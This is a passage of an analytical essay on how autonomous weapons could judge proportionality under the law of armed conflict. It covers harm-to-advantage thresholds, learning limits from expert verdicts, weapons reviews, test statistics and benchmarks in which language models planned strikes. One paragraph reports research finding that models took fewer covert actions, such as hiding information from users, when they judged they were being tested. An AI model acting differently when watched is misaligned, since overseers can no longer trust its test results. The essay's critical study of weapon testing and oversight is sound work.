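Knowing all the facts would still not settle the last part of the judgement. Zając imagines an attack that will certainly kill three enemy soldiers and two civilians, with no other effects. He thinks the attack might be acceptable in fierce urban fighting and less so in most other circumstances, though it would almost certainly not break the law. Someone could disagree with him without being wrong about any of the facts.

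One response is to sort harm and advantage into classes. Wright uses three for each: marginal, moderate and substantial. Marginal harm for a substantial advantage is proportionate, and the reverse is excessive. Zając objects that this only moves the vagueness, because people who disagreed about "excessive" can now disagree about "moderate".

The roboticist Ronald Arkin used a larger grid, five classes by four, in his 2009 book on governing lethal behaviour in robots. His "ethical governor" is software that sits between the part of a weapon that proposes an attack and the part that carries it out. It first checks the proposal against written prohibitions. To assess proportionality, it then searches the available weapons and firing positions for combinations that would destroy the target, and estimates the harm from each. It discards combinations whose harm is too great for the target's military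 importance and prefers the least harmful of the rest. If none remain, the weapon does not fire.

Testers can check much of a proportionality judgement. They can verify that the search did not skip a less harmful weapon, and they can compare the harm estimates with trial results. But the rule for what counts as "too great" contains a value judgement that somebody has to supply, and testers cannot check it by running the software again.

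The simplest such rule needs only one number. Let *H* be the expected harm and *A* the military advantage. The weapon may attack only if

*H* ≤ *kA*.

If *H* counts expected deaths, *k* is the number of expected deaths the rule allows per unit of advantage. If the unit is one working launcher, then *A* = 1 in the launcher case, and *k* = 2 gives the limit of 2. A target worth three launchers would have a limit of 6, and a target worth nothing a limit of zero.

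The verdict depends on *k* and *A* only through their product, so doubling every advantage score and halving *k* changes no decision. Unless somebody has fixed the scale of *A* separately, nobody can tell from a list of the attacks a system permitted and those it refused whether it overvalues targets or undervalues civilians.

Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, describe a hypothetical targeting system that uses the same rule, which they write as harm divided by advantage. People label possible results of attacks with numbers for values such as military advantage and civilian life, and a learned model extends those labels to new situations. The legal test is an explicit comparison with a threshold, kept outside the model. They propose checking the learned parts statistically and the legal test by formal and legal analysis.

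Dividing harm by advantage makes the threshold visible, but part of the valuation is in the labels. Suppose the threshold is 0.3 and an attack has a harm score of 2. If the labellers gave similar targets an advantage of 5, the ratio is 0.4 and the system refuses the attack. If they gave those targets an advantage of 10, the ratio is 0.2 and the system permits it, but a lawyer who inspected only the threshold would see no difference between the two cases.

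### Two limits of 2 on the same forecast

The formula still does not specify what to use as *H*. In the launcher case, the weapon's forecast was a 70% probability of no deaths, a 20% probability of 3 deaths and a 10% probability of 9 deaths.

| Rule with a limit of 2 | Relevant figure | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The most likely number of deaths must not exceed 2 | 0 | Permit |
| The mean must not exceed 2 | 1.5 | Permit |
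| No outcome with a probability of at least 10% may exceed 2 deaths | 9 deaths at 10%, 3 deaths at 20% | Forbid |

The commander who typed in "2" may not have known which rule the software would apply.

The mean is useful because it can be added across attacks. A commander who expects 100 such attacks can estimate that they would kill about 150 civilians. But attacks with the same mean can carry very different risks. A strike near a chemical plant with one chance in 1,000 of killing 1,500 people also has a mean of 1.5 deaths, so the weapon would treat it the same as the strike on the launcher.

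A rule that forbids an attack if any single outcome with at least a 10% probability involves more than 2 deaths would block an attack with a 30% chance of 9 deaths. But if the software split that 30% into thirty slightly different outcomes of 1% each, none would reach 10% and the rule would allow the attack. Limiting the total probability of more than 2 deaths is safer, because that total stays at 30% however finely the software divides the outcomes. Somebody would still have to choose the acceptable probability.

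### Learning the limit from expert verdicts

A developer might try to avoid choosing *k* by training a system on attacks that experts have judged. According to Zając, Arkin considered letting weapons imitate and extend human proportionality judgements in this way. Suppose the experts agree on four examples:

| Attack | *H* | *A* | Experts' verdict | Limit if *k* = 2 | Limit if *k* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
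| Example 1 | 1 | 2 | Permit | 4 | 6 |
| Example 2 | 3 | 2 | Permit | 4 | 6 |
| Example 3 | 12 | 3 | Refuse | 6 | 9 |
| Example 4 | 20 | 4 | Refuse | 8 | 12 |
| New attack | 5 | 2 | None | 4, so refuse | 6, so permit |

Both values of *k* fit all four examples, as does any other value from 1.5 up to but not including 4. The developer could train the system twice on the same data, from different random starting points, and get 2 the first time and 3 the second. Both versions would have a perfect score but disagree about the new attack.

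One trained network can contain the same conflict. It might act as if *k* were 2 when a report mentions a house and 3 when it mentions a farm, because no training example penalised the difference. Two attacks with identical harm and advantage could then get opposite verdicts.

More examples with ratios between 1.5 and 4 would narrow the range. But experts are likely to disagree about those cases, so the value the system learns would depend on which experts the developer asked. If the developer leaves the disputed cases out, the training data looks cleaner, but *k* could still be anywhere between 1.5 and 4. Zając doubts that lawyers and ethicists could yet assemble a good enough set of solved cases, and he would rather give a weapon direct instructions where people can write them.

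### Limits that people set in advance

Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, two American military lawyers, proposed direct instructions of this kind in 2013. People would set a conservative maximum level of collateral damage for each type of target and adjust it as circumstances changed.

Conservative limits are easier to verify because a reviewer doesn't have to find the correct *k*. Suppose that, for a given type of target, the strictest competent commander would accept *k* = 1 and the most permissive would accept 5. If the weapon uses a *k* of 1 or less, does not underestimate the harm and does not overestimate the advantage, then every attack it permits would satisfy even the strictest commander. However, the weapon will also rule out many lawful attacks, and people on the attacker's side will die because some of those attacks were not made. If the strictest commander would accept no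 deaths at all, the weapon can attack only where the expected number of deaths is zero.

Zając reviews three solutions. The first accepts that restriction, so armed forces would use autonomous weapons only where civilians are absent or where precautions remove the danger to them. He thinks this covers most naval targets, almost all aerial ones, and some deserts, jungles and fortified zones. A reviewer then has to establish whether any civilians were there, which is a factual question.

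In the second, a commander picks a specific target, assesses its value and decides how much harm would be excessive. When the weapon arrives, it estimates the harm and attacks only if the estimate is within that limit. Zając says that human pilots already work this way, and he thinks that a pilot, unlike software, might underestimate the harm because he wants the strike to go ahead. The commander's judgement needs an expiry date because the target's value can change. A rail link that matters today will probably matter tomorrow, but a building at the centre of the enemy's defences may have no military value within an hour.

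The third solution puts a "price tag" on a whole class of targets. Every few days, commanders would decide how many civilian deaths they would accept for destroying, say, one tank in one sector of the front. This limit would reflect only the harm that losing a tank always does to the enemy, and the weapon would treat any further tactical value as zero. Zając concludes that the weapon would usually underestimate the advantage and so attack less often than a human crew.

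That conclusion depends on the target still working. Zając concedes that a weapon will probably fail to recognise some abandoned or broken vehicles and says commanders must allow for this. If one launcher in four is useless, and nobody can feasibly find out which, the expected advantage of attacking a launcher falls by a quarter and the limit should fall from 2 to 1.5. If a closer look would reveal that a launcher has a broken axle, lowering the average limit is not enough, because almost any civilian death would be excessive in an attack on that launcher.

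Several writers object to assigning fixed values to targets. Marcus Wagner argues that nobody can determine in advance what destroying a radar at a particular moment is worth. Zając agrees if "in advance" means before the war, but not if it means an hour before the attack, since artillery crews also commit to an attack before the shell lands. Louise Doswald-Beck says that nobody can state that a factory is worth a given number of civilians. Zając answers that reasonable people can agree that 100 civilian deaths are usually too many for one tank and that one death usually is not. This is a fair defence of rough limits, but it leaves open how to judge an attack expected to kill between 2 and 99 civilians.

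Daniele Amoroso objects that assigning numerical values to civilians turns the judgement into mere arithmetic. Zając replies that hospitals use triage rules and governments use formulas to distribute vaccines, and few people would prefer a local doctor's intuition. The comparison supports his case less than he suggests, because patients who wait for a vaccine belong to the community that the formula serves, whereas an armed force sets the values for civilians who usually live on the other side and have no say in them.

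### Does a computed verdict count as a legal judgement?

A more basic objection is that a machine's verdict on excessiveness is a different kind of thing from a legal judgement, even if the two happen to agree. The Asser Institute (2023), a research centre for international law in The Hague, summarises an article in which its researcher Taylor Woodcock makes this case against systems that recommend whether an attack is proportionate. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

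1. The law requires a decision about this attack in its own circumstances, including a decision about which circumstances matter.
2. A learned system judges an attack by how it fits the patterns in earlier data.
3. Harm and advantage have no common unit, so comparing them takes a qualitative judgement that commanders learn through training, experience and shared practice. A statistical model has to turn both into numbers.
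4. The comparison involves valuing human life, which a machine cannot do because it is neither sentient nor mortal.
5. A system's output is therefore no substitute for the judgement, and such systems are unfit for recommending verdicts on proportionality.

The second premise is weaker than it looks, because commanders also learn from past cases, and learning from examples does not by itself make an answer wrong. Testers can investigate whether a system detects that a new case differs from its training data. The third premise is right that the software's designers have to choose a trade-off, but a commander who approves one attack and refuses another has also made one, even if no one wrote it down.

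The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. If lawful judgement requires a judge who can value life, no test score could qualify a machine, even one that agreed with the best commanders in every case. The reasonable commander standard does not settle whether the premise is true. The standard is based on what a competent commander could have concluded, which suggests that only the conclusion matters, but Article 57 places the duty on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and the drafters had people in mind. The premise is also a much stronger objection to a machine that decides what is excessive than to one that applies a limit set by a human. The person who set the limit has valued the lives, although for a class of attacks and without knowing who would be in the house.

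Dorsey, Bo's co-author on decision-support systems, makes a related argument that focuses more on how numbers affect people. She starts from the premise that civilian harm includes things that are hard to count, such as displacement, mental injury and lost livelihoods. She argues that armed forces have a history of treating what they can count as what matters, which she traces back to the security scores US forces gave Vietnamese hamlets. She also argues that a number influences the officers who see it. Once 20 deaths is the threshold for asking a superior, 15 starts to look acceptable, and officers may stop looking for ways to reduce the 15. She concludes that calculation can inform the judgement but must never replace it, and that even advisory figures can distort it. Her argument is partly a prediction about behaviour, so evidence could support or undermine it. Gersten's story about silencing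 the lawyers with a number is an example of the kind of influence she warns about.

Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, show how far a calculated score can differ from the legal question. They simulated an officer and a decision-support system planning a cyber attack on air defences in a coastal city, and calculated a "proportionality score" over an hour. The score began slightly positive and later fell, partly because their model ties military advantage to how much authority the officer gives the system. When trust in the system collapsed, the calculated advantage of the attack fell too, even though the air defences were worth as much as before.

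Commanders already use numbers. They read casualty estimates, and for years they worked under cut-off values. Defenders of computation can cite this practice against anyone who would exclude figures altogether, but neither Woodcock nor Dorsey goes that far. A casualty estimate predicts harm without settling whether an attack is proportionate. A cut-off value is closer to a decision, but an officer could ask a superior for permission to exceed it and could refuse an attack that fell below it.

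A better reply is that people can inspect an explicit valuation and argue over it. Readers can find the fault in Maathuis and Cools's score because the equations are published. They can also find one in a second formula by Kwik and colleagues. It represents the duty to minimise harm by choosing the option with the lowest ratio of harm to advantage. An option that causes no harm has a ratio of zero, so it beats every harmful option even if it achieves a hundredth of the advantage. Yet Kwik and colleagues say the law lets a commander reject a precaution that sacrifices too much advantage. Their design separately checks options against the commander's minimum goals, which might rule out an option that achieves so little. A lawyer can work through all of this on paper before anyone builds the weapon.

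An officer who says that an attack "felt proportionate" gives a critic much less to examine. But this reply applies only to valuations that people have written down, such as a *k* of 2 with a stated scale for *A*. A network trained on expert verdicts also has an implicit exchange rate between lives and advantage, but that rate is not written down anywhere in the network.

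## Testing the system before it is used

To check a trained network's judgements, testers have to give it attacks to judge, and then count its mistakes. What they learn depends on how many attacks they try and how closely those attacks resemble the ones the system will meet in war.

### Weapons reviews under Article 36

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The article does not prescribe any tests or oblige the state to publish its findings. The ICRC's Commentary limits the review to the weapon's normal use, as the state expects it at the time. Reviewers need not foresee every misuse, because people can misuse almost any weapon.

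Reviewers of an ordinary bomb leave proportionality almost entirely to the commander. They check that no treaty bans the bomb, that crews can aim it at a military objective, and that it does not cause unnecessary suffering. Dropping it on a crowded market to kill one sentry would be unlawful, but that would be a bad decision by whoever ordered the attack, so it gives reviewers no reason to reject the bomb.

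The loitering munition in the launcher case makes part of that decision itself. It may approve an attack that causes excessive harm while working as its makers built it and without being misused. Its judgement is part of its normal use, so reviewers have to assess it. They do this months or years before anyone knows where a launcher will stand or what destroying it will achieve, so they cannot determine whether any particular attack will be proportionate. At best they can estimate how often the weapon would approve an attack that it should refuse, and Article 36 doesn't specify what rate would be too high.

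Reviewers can narrow their task by attaching conditions to their approval. They might find that the weapon would be lawful at sea but unlawful in a town, and the state could turn that finding into operating limits. This works well when the condition is easy to check, such as staying within a boundary on a map. "Only where few civilians are present" is a poor condition because whoever activates the weapon then has to make the forecast that the reviewers were supposed to assess.

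If the weapon itself judges whether expected civilian harm is excessive, reviewers also need to test it on attacks for which the correct judgement is known, but experts agree only on the clear cases.

### What the United States requires

Testing before use depends mostly on national rules. At the UN talks in September 2026, diplomats removed from the draft text a requirement that autonomous weapons function predictably and safely, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a Romanian article that relays the Washington Post's reporting.

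The United States has not joined the Protocol, but it reviews new weapons under its own policy. Its main rules on autonomy are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year (Mondaq, *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*). The order was meant to account for AI's rapidly evolving capabilities (AP, *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans*, 2026). The deadline fell in early September, but Adevărul reports that the department had not published a new version by the end of that month, so the January 2023 text was still the latest known version in late 2026.

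That text requires "rigorous" checks of hardware and software and "realistic" testing, during development and under operational conditions. The tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as anticipated against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. They must also show that it will finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended or, if it cannot, will break off or request operator input. Finally, they must show that it is robust enough to keep failures rare and limited.

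Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three again before fielding. The exceptions include operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or ships against incoming attacks, provided they target objects, not people.

The directive's policy section does not define "sufficient confidence" as a number of trials or an acceptable failure rate. It leaves minimum thresholds of risk and reliability to the under secretary for research and engineering, and guidance on testing AI to the department's chief digital and AI officer. It also does not set a separate test for proportionality. An official following it would still have to decide how many wrongful approvals are tolerable.

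In mid-2026 a Senate committee approved a bill that would write the directive's review process into law and specify criteria for testing. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the bill would give much of this work to the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds. The bill would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

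The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed one official on each of 10 military AI projects, out of more than 300. Three officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI. The sample is small and includes surveillance and planning tools, and some projects were at an early stage. The tenets come from a memo separate from the directive, so the answers do not show that anyone broke the directive.

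### How many clean trials are enough

Let *p* be the probability that a system wrongly approves an attack in a test. If the trials are independent, the probability of getting through *n* of them without a single wrongful approval is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers look for the value of *p* at which a clean run becomes unlikely, conventionally 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

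*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a system completes *n* trials without a wrongful approval, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. A system with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of completing that many trials without a failure. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure. With 136, they can only show a rate below about 2.2%.

A single failure makes the test longer:

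| Wrongful approvals in the test | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | about 6,300 |

Even a wrongful approval rate of 1 in 1,000 might not satisfy a cautious reviewer, because an armed force that used the system to judge 10,000 attacks could expect up to 10 wrongful approvals.

Testers also have to state which trials the error rate covers. If a system makes no errors in 3,000 trials, of which 2,700 called for an attack and 300 for a refusal, the upper bound on its rate of wrongful approvals is 0.1% across all the trials. Across the 300 in which a wrongful approval was possible, the bound is 1%. If the system should refuse half the attacks it judges in the next war, wrongful approvals could make up 0.5% of its decisions, five times the bound for the whole test. A system that refuses everything would never wrongly approve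 an attack, so testers have to count wrongful refusals as well.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. A developer could reach 3,000 trials by writing 30 scenarios and making 100 small variations of each, with a different time of day or a truck moved a few metres. If the system either handles a scenario correctly in all its variations or fails in all of them, the developer has effectively run only 30 trials. The bound is then nearly 10%, rather than the 0.1% that 3,000 independent trials would give.

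### Why a war differs from the test

The bound applies to the attacks in the next war only if the trials are a fair sample of them, and testers cannot sample from a war that has not begun. They can get a fair sample when testing a factory sensor, because next month's products will look much like last month's.

People behave differently when a war reaches them. A system might learn from peacetime data that houses on the edge of a town are mostly empty at noon. Then the centre of the town comes under fire and families move to the edge. Only a small share of attacks needs to fall outside the tested conditions to spoil the result. If the system fails 0.1% of the time in familiar conditions and 20% of the time in unfamiliar ones, and 5% of its attacks happen in unfamiliar ones, the overall rate is

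0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 20% ≈ 1.1%.

That is eleven times the rate in familiar conditions.

Enemies make this worse because they choose the conditions. A flaw that affects 1 scene in 10,000 hardly matters if scenes arise by chance. But if the enemy discovers that the weapon treats dark windows as a sign that a house is empty, it can park every launcher beside an occupied house and order the residents to keep the lights off. The enemy might do this to provoke a massacre and publicise it. It could also hang washing outside empty buildings so that the weapon overestimates the harm and leaves the launchers alone. Testers can ask a team to play the enemy, as the directive's reference to adaptive adversaries suggests. Such a team finds flaws, but its success rate does not show how often a real enemy would find them.

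Smoke, jamming or a cracked lens can also hide people who should be included in the forecast, and a broken radio link can keep a report from reaching the weapon. Testers can simulate each fault, but combinations are harder to cover, since 10 faults that may each be present or absent give 1,024 combinations.

Testers could divide the conditions into classes and establish a separate bound on the error rate for each. With 20 combinations of terrain, target type and sensor condition, a bound of 1 in 1,000 for every class requires 60,000 trials without an error. The weapon would also need to recognise conditions outside all 20 classes and hold its fire, and testers would have to check that it does so in conditions they had not thought of when they listed the classes.

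Simulation makes it practical to run that many trials, but a simulator contains its designers' assumptions. If they never placed displaced families in a house beside a launcher, the weapon could pass a million simulated trials and still make the mistake in the launcher case.

Tests of some language models, which are learned systems that respond to text with text, may not show how the models will behave in real use. Apollo Research and OpenAI found in September 2025 that models took fewer covert actions, such as hiding information from their users, when they reasoned that they were being tested. The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 said that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

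### Two experiments with language models

Published tests of how learned systems handle the law of armed conflict mostly involve general-purpose language models, because researchers can access them. One recent experiment scored single decisions against legal checklists, and another followed models through a crisis lasting several turns.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built the 136 scenarios in *WARBENCH* from conflict databases and ICRC case records of conflicts since 1945. They removed the names of countries and places and cut long wars down to single engagements. The scenarios included human shields, cultural sites, objects with both civilian and military uses, and military targets next to protected buildings. Two experts in military law annotated each scenario. The tested model played a tactical commander and wrote a plan.

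Three military-law experts turned the legal principles into checklists. Three language models then judged every plan against the checklists, and the majority decided. A model's compliance score is the share of the scenarios' legal constraints that its plans respected. Li and colleagues tested nine models and repeated parts of the test with two changes. Five models could reason at length before answering, and the researchers compared their scores with and without that reasoning. They also compressed the three smallest models by storing their internal numbers with 4 bits each instead of 16, as an engineer might to fit a model into a drone.

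| Model | Legal compliance | With explicit reasoning | After compression to 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 94.5% | – |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 91.5% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% | 89.1% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2% | – | – |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 79.0% | 84.5% | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75.6% | – | – |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5% | 42.4% | 14.5% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 35.0% | – | 12.0% |
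| Llama 3.2 3B | 31.0% | – | 7.5% |

The best model still broke about 1 constraint in 12. The small models, which a weapon could most plausibly carry on board, often authorised strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning that the law protects them. Without compression, they also took about half a minute per decision on a gaming laptop, well over the researchers' tactical limit of 5 seconds.

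Explicit reasoning raised compliance by 3.8 percentage points on average. The gain for any one model is small, but all five improved, which is some evidence of a real effect. Li and colleagues think it helps because models that write out their steps are more likely to mention a legal constraint before they choose. Whether the written steps produced the choice is a separate question.

The researchers also deleted sentences from the scenarios to imitate missing information. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.84 for decision quality with the full text, 0.74 with 40% of the text missing and 0.52 with 60% missing. Contradictory reports reduced decision quality more, and the same model scored 0.48 at the 40% level. When much of the text was missing, the models seldom became more cautious or asked for clarification. If a scenario still gave troop numbers but no longer described the terrain and nearby civilians,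 the models often just compared the troop numbers.

These figures do not measure legality, because the quality score awards points for choosing priority targets, allocating forces, timing and protecting one's own troops, but none for sparing civilians. A weapon that attacked because it had lost the report about the families in the house could get full marks. The described behaviour is still worrying. A better experiment would remove only the information about civilians and count how often the system still approves the attack.

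In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises set in three regions. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 played the parties and chose actions over several turns, so early choices could affect later ones. All three models targeted civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5.

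Drinkall also measured how much civilian harm the models tolerated, using a simulated version of the casualty values that US forces once attached to strikes. The mean value rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A test that presents one attack at a time would miss a change like this, so testers should also use long sequences if the weapon will make many decisions in a row.

### How little the experiments isolate proportionality

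Both experiments gave text to language models and scored their written answers, and neither tested a weapon. The munition in the launcher case has to forecast deaths from sensor data instead. Drinkall says that the results do not predict how models adapted for military use would behave.

The models are also out of date. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 were old when WARBENCH appeared. By late 2026, newer models had replaced DeepSeek-V3.2, Llama 4 and the three closed models in WARBENCH. Phi-3 Mini and Llama 3.2 date from 2024. The percentages are therefore poor evidence about current systems. It is still worth testing newer models for the sharp loss of compliance after compression and the rise in tolerated harm over a crisis.

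WARBENCH's scores also depend on its judges. GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2 judged the plans of all nine models, including their own. The researchers checked the judging method against human experts on 27 scenarios. With the checklists, Claude and GPT-5.4 Pro each matched the experts on 25 scenarios, and DeepSeek-V3.2 matched them on 23. A single judge's error rate of 7% to 15% is as large as the best model's 8% violation rate. The majority of three judges may do better, but not if they make the same mistakes. The checklists helped. The five models that Li and colleagues tried as judges agreed with the experts 88.9% of the time on average with the checklists, and 71.1% without them.

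Refusals also make the ranking harder to interpret, because the models' scores do not cover the same set of attacks. GPT-5.4 Pro declined to answer 18.4% of the scenarios and Qwen3.5-4B declined 0.7%. All three closed models refused the scenarios from the Arab–Israeli conflict.

Disproportionate force made up 38% of all violations in WARBENCH, more than any other kind. But nobody can turn that share into a failure rate without knowing how many times a model could have used disproportionate force. A model that handled proportionality well and hospitals badly could also have the same overall compliance score as one that did the reverse. Even a high score would show only that the plans passed the checklist. The experts based the checklist's comparison of harm and advantage on earlier cases, so it is weakest on attacks unlike any of them.

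Drinkall's breach rates concern distinction. The measure of tolerated harm comes closer to proportionality, but in the formula *H* ≤ *kA* it covers only the harm, *H*, and not the military advantage, *A*. The models accepted two-thirds more harm in the late turns. If the targets were more valuable by then, *k* could have stayed constant. If the targets were worth the same throughout, *k* rose by two-thirds, and a commander would have good reason to worry.

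An experiment that tests only proportionality would keep the target lawful, rule out less harmful ways of attacking it, and vary only the civilian harm and the military advantage. Statman and colleagues designed their scenarios for human experts along these lines, and researchers could give similar ones to a machine.

Li and colleagues report that each scenario took three to five hours to check and annotate. At that pace, 3,000 scenarios would take 9,000 to 15,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for five to eight people. The number of scenarios is therefore a smaller obstacle than it first appears. An armed force can manage that much work once, though repeating it for every new version of the software would be harder.

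### Retraining and repeat review

An engineer who changes one rule in a rule-based program can work out which decisions the change could affect. Retraining a network adjusts many of its internal numbers at once, and any decision might change. If a network completes 3,000 trials without a failure, its failure rate is probably below 0.1%, but testers have no comparable estimate for a retrained version until they test it.

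WARBENCH shows that compressing a model, a seemingly minor change, can greatly affect its compliance. Storing Llama 3.2's numbers less precisely, with no further training, cut its compliance from 31.0% to 7.5%. If a developer ran the legal tests on a full-sized model and then compressed it for the weapon, the results would not describe the system in use.

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires testing of any change made after the first operational tests, and monitoring to detect when a new design or environment calls for more tests. A modified weapon needs new senior approval if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected countermeasures differ so substantially that the earlier approval no longer covers it. Someone has to decide what counts as a substantial difference, and they would be guessing without tests of the new version.

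Testers can start by rerunning the old trials, which catches decisions that have become worse. But developers who see the same 3,000 cases every time will start to fix those cases specifically, so testers also need fresh cases that the developers have not seen. Repeated testing also gives faulty versions more chances to pass by luck. A version that wrongly approves exactly 1 attack in 1,000 has a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a wrong approval. If a developer submits 20 such versions, one will pass on average, and the developer may be tempted to report only that one.

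Comparing a new version directly with the old one can save much of the work. Testers give both versions the same 30,000 recorded situations, without asking experts for the right answers. If the versions agree on every one, the 3/*n* rule puts their rate of disagreement below 0.01%. The new version can only make a new mistake where it disagrees with the old one, so if the old version's rate of wrongful approvals is below 0.1%, the new version's is below 0.11%. (Each bound has 95% confidence, so the sum has at least 90%.) The versions will probably disagree somewhere. If they disagree on 60 situations, experts can study only those 60. However, this method misses mistakes that both versions make, and it works only if the recorded situations resemble the ones to come.

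A weapon that keeps learning in the field is much harder to review. If each of 100 weapons learns from its own missions, the armed force soon has 100 different systems, and running 3,000 trials on each would take 300,000 trials. A weapon also might see what happened after the attacks it made, but never what would have happened in those it rejected. Even for the attacks it made, what it observes afterwards does not show whether the harm was excessive. An enemy who understood how the weapon learned could stage scenes to mistrain it.

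The simplest remedy is to freeze the software before the weapon is deployed, so that it records data but doesn't change itself. Developers can train a new version on the recordings, and testers can examine that version before anyone installs it. This takes time, and in a war where the enemy changes tactics every week, an old version may forecast harm less accurately than an untested new one. Reviewers then have to weigh the risk of keeping the old version against the risk of installing the new one. Even a quick comparison of the two versions on recent recordings is much better than none.

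Reviewers are under pressure to work faster. On 28 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on weapons that shoot down drones. It calls for legal reviews within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, and forbids the services to repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Because these weapons mostly target machines and delay can get people killed, the haste is easier to defend than it would be for a weapon that attacks launchers beside houses. But the rule on repeat reviews leaves a gap for learned software. A developer could describe compression as a routine change that creates no new risk, and without a new test nobody would have evidence to contradict that.

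## Whether the system's reasons can be reviewed

A system can pass its tests and still attack for a bad reason. Suppose the weapon in the launcher case predicted that the house was empty because the windows were dark. That prediction would be wrong whenever a family switched off its lights to hide. Someone who knew only the weapon's success rate might not discover this fault until people had died, but if they knew the reason for the prediction, they could correct the fault or forbid attacks at night.

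### Three sources of opacity

A reviewer may fail to find out why a weapon attacked because nobody will hand over the records. Disclosure solves that problem, but the reviewer may still be unable to understand the records, or they may not contain the answer in any readable form.

The records are often secret. *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025) discusses a book by the law professor Ashley Deeks, who describes AI in national security as a black box inside the older black box of government secrecy. *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025) reviews the book and summarises its predictions. Deeks expects government lawyers to struggle to trace the data behind an algorithm, especially if a contractor trained it. Members of Congress may not learn what part an autonomous system played in civilian harm, so they may not know which incidents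 to investigate. Companies might also refuse to share their data or algorithms with the government because they are trade secrets, so even a military lawyer with every clearance could be unable to review them.

Disclosure would solve this, and it need not be public. If an armed force published the fact that its weapon treats dark windows as a sign of an empty house, the enemy could park its launchers beside houses with lit windows to deter an attack. An inspector with security clearance could review the same information without that risk. Patel also thinks governments can release more than people assume. The United States has published redacted opinions of its secret surveillance court, and the public has learned from them how some programmes work.

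Disclosure is much less useful to a reviewer who lacks expertise. Patel asks whether members of Congress and their staff could evaluate information about military AI if they received it. Governments can fix this by hiring or training people, but a proportionality review requires expertise in both machine learning and targeting law, and few people have both.

The complexity of the model remains a problem even for its own engineers. A network may contain a billion adjustable numbers. Reading them at one per second would take about 32 years, and none would be labelled "house looks empty". *Algorithmic fog of war*, an article on opaque AI under the law of armed conflict, points out that opacity comes in degrees, since some models allow a rough ranking of the factors behind an output. It also warns that a system can be opaque even if people can interpret each of its models. For example, the reason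 for an attack could lie in how three models interact, with one detecting dark windows, another inferring from this that nobody is home, and a third choosing when to attack.

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing on decision-support systems, divides opacity into finer categories. One is procedural opacity, which includes missing documentation and lack of time. Disclosure cannot help with missing documentation, because the records were never kept.

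### What the reviewer needs to learn

A reviewer of a proportionality judgement needs to know:

- which facts affected the forecast of harm and the estimate of military advantage
- how the system weighed the harm against the advantage
- which alternatives it considered, such as waiting, using a smaller munition or not attacking.

The alternatives mostly concern the duty to take precautions, but they also affect proportionality, because the expected harm depends on how and when the weapon attacks.

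In the launcher case, the reviewer can ask the commander why a limit of 2 expected deaths was acceptable, so reviewing the weighing doesn't require examining the network. If a written procedure searched for alternatives, a log can list them. But the network produced the 70% probability that nobody would die, and how it did so is still unknown. If the weapon, rather than the commander, had determined what was excessive, the weighing would be inside the network too.

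Four methods might supply the missing reasons:

| Method | Facts that counted | Weighing of harm and advantage | Alternatives considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution: give each input a share of the output | Partly | No | No |
| Counterfactual queries: change a fact and run the system again | Yes, for the facts the reviewer tries | The point where the verdict changes | Partly, by offering the system a better option |
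| A model simple enough to read | Yes, unless another network supplies the facts | Yes | Yes, if the search is written out |
| Reasoning written by a language model | Only if the account is accurate | Only if the account is accurate | Only if the account is accurate |

### Feature attribution

Suppose the network responds to two facts about the house: the windows are dark and no vehicle is parked outside. Its forecasts are:

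| Windows | Vehicle outside | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Lit | Yes | 4 |
| Dark | Yes | 1.5 |
| Lit | No | 1.5 |
| Dark | No | 1.5 |

Either sign of absence is enough to lower the forecast from 4 to 1.5. The reviewer wants to know how much of that 2.5 drop the dark windows caused.

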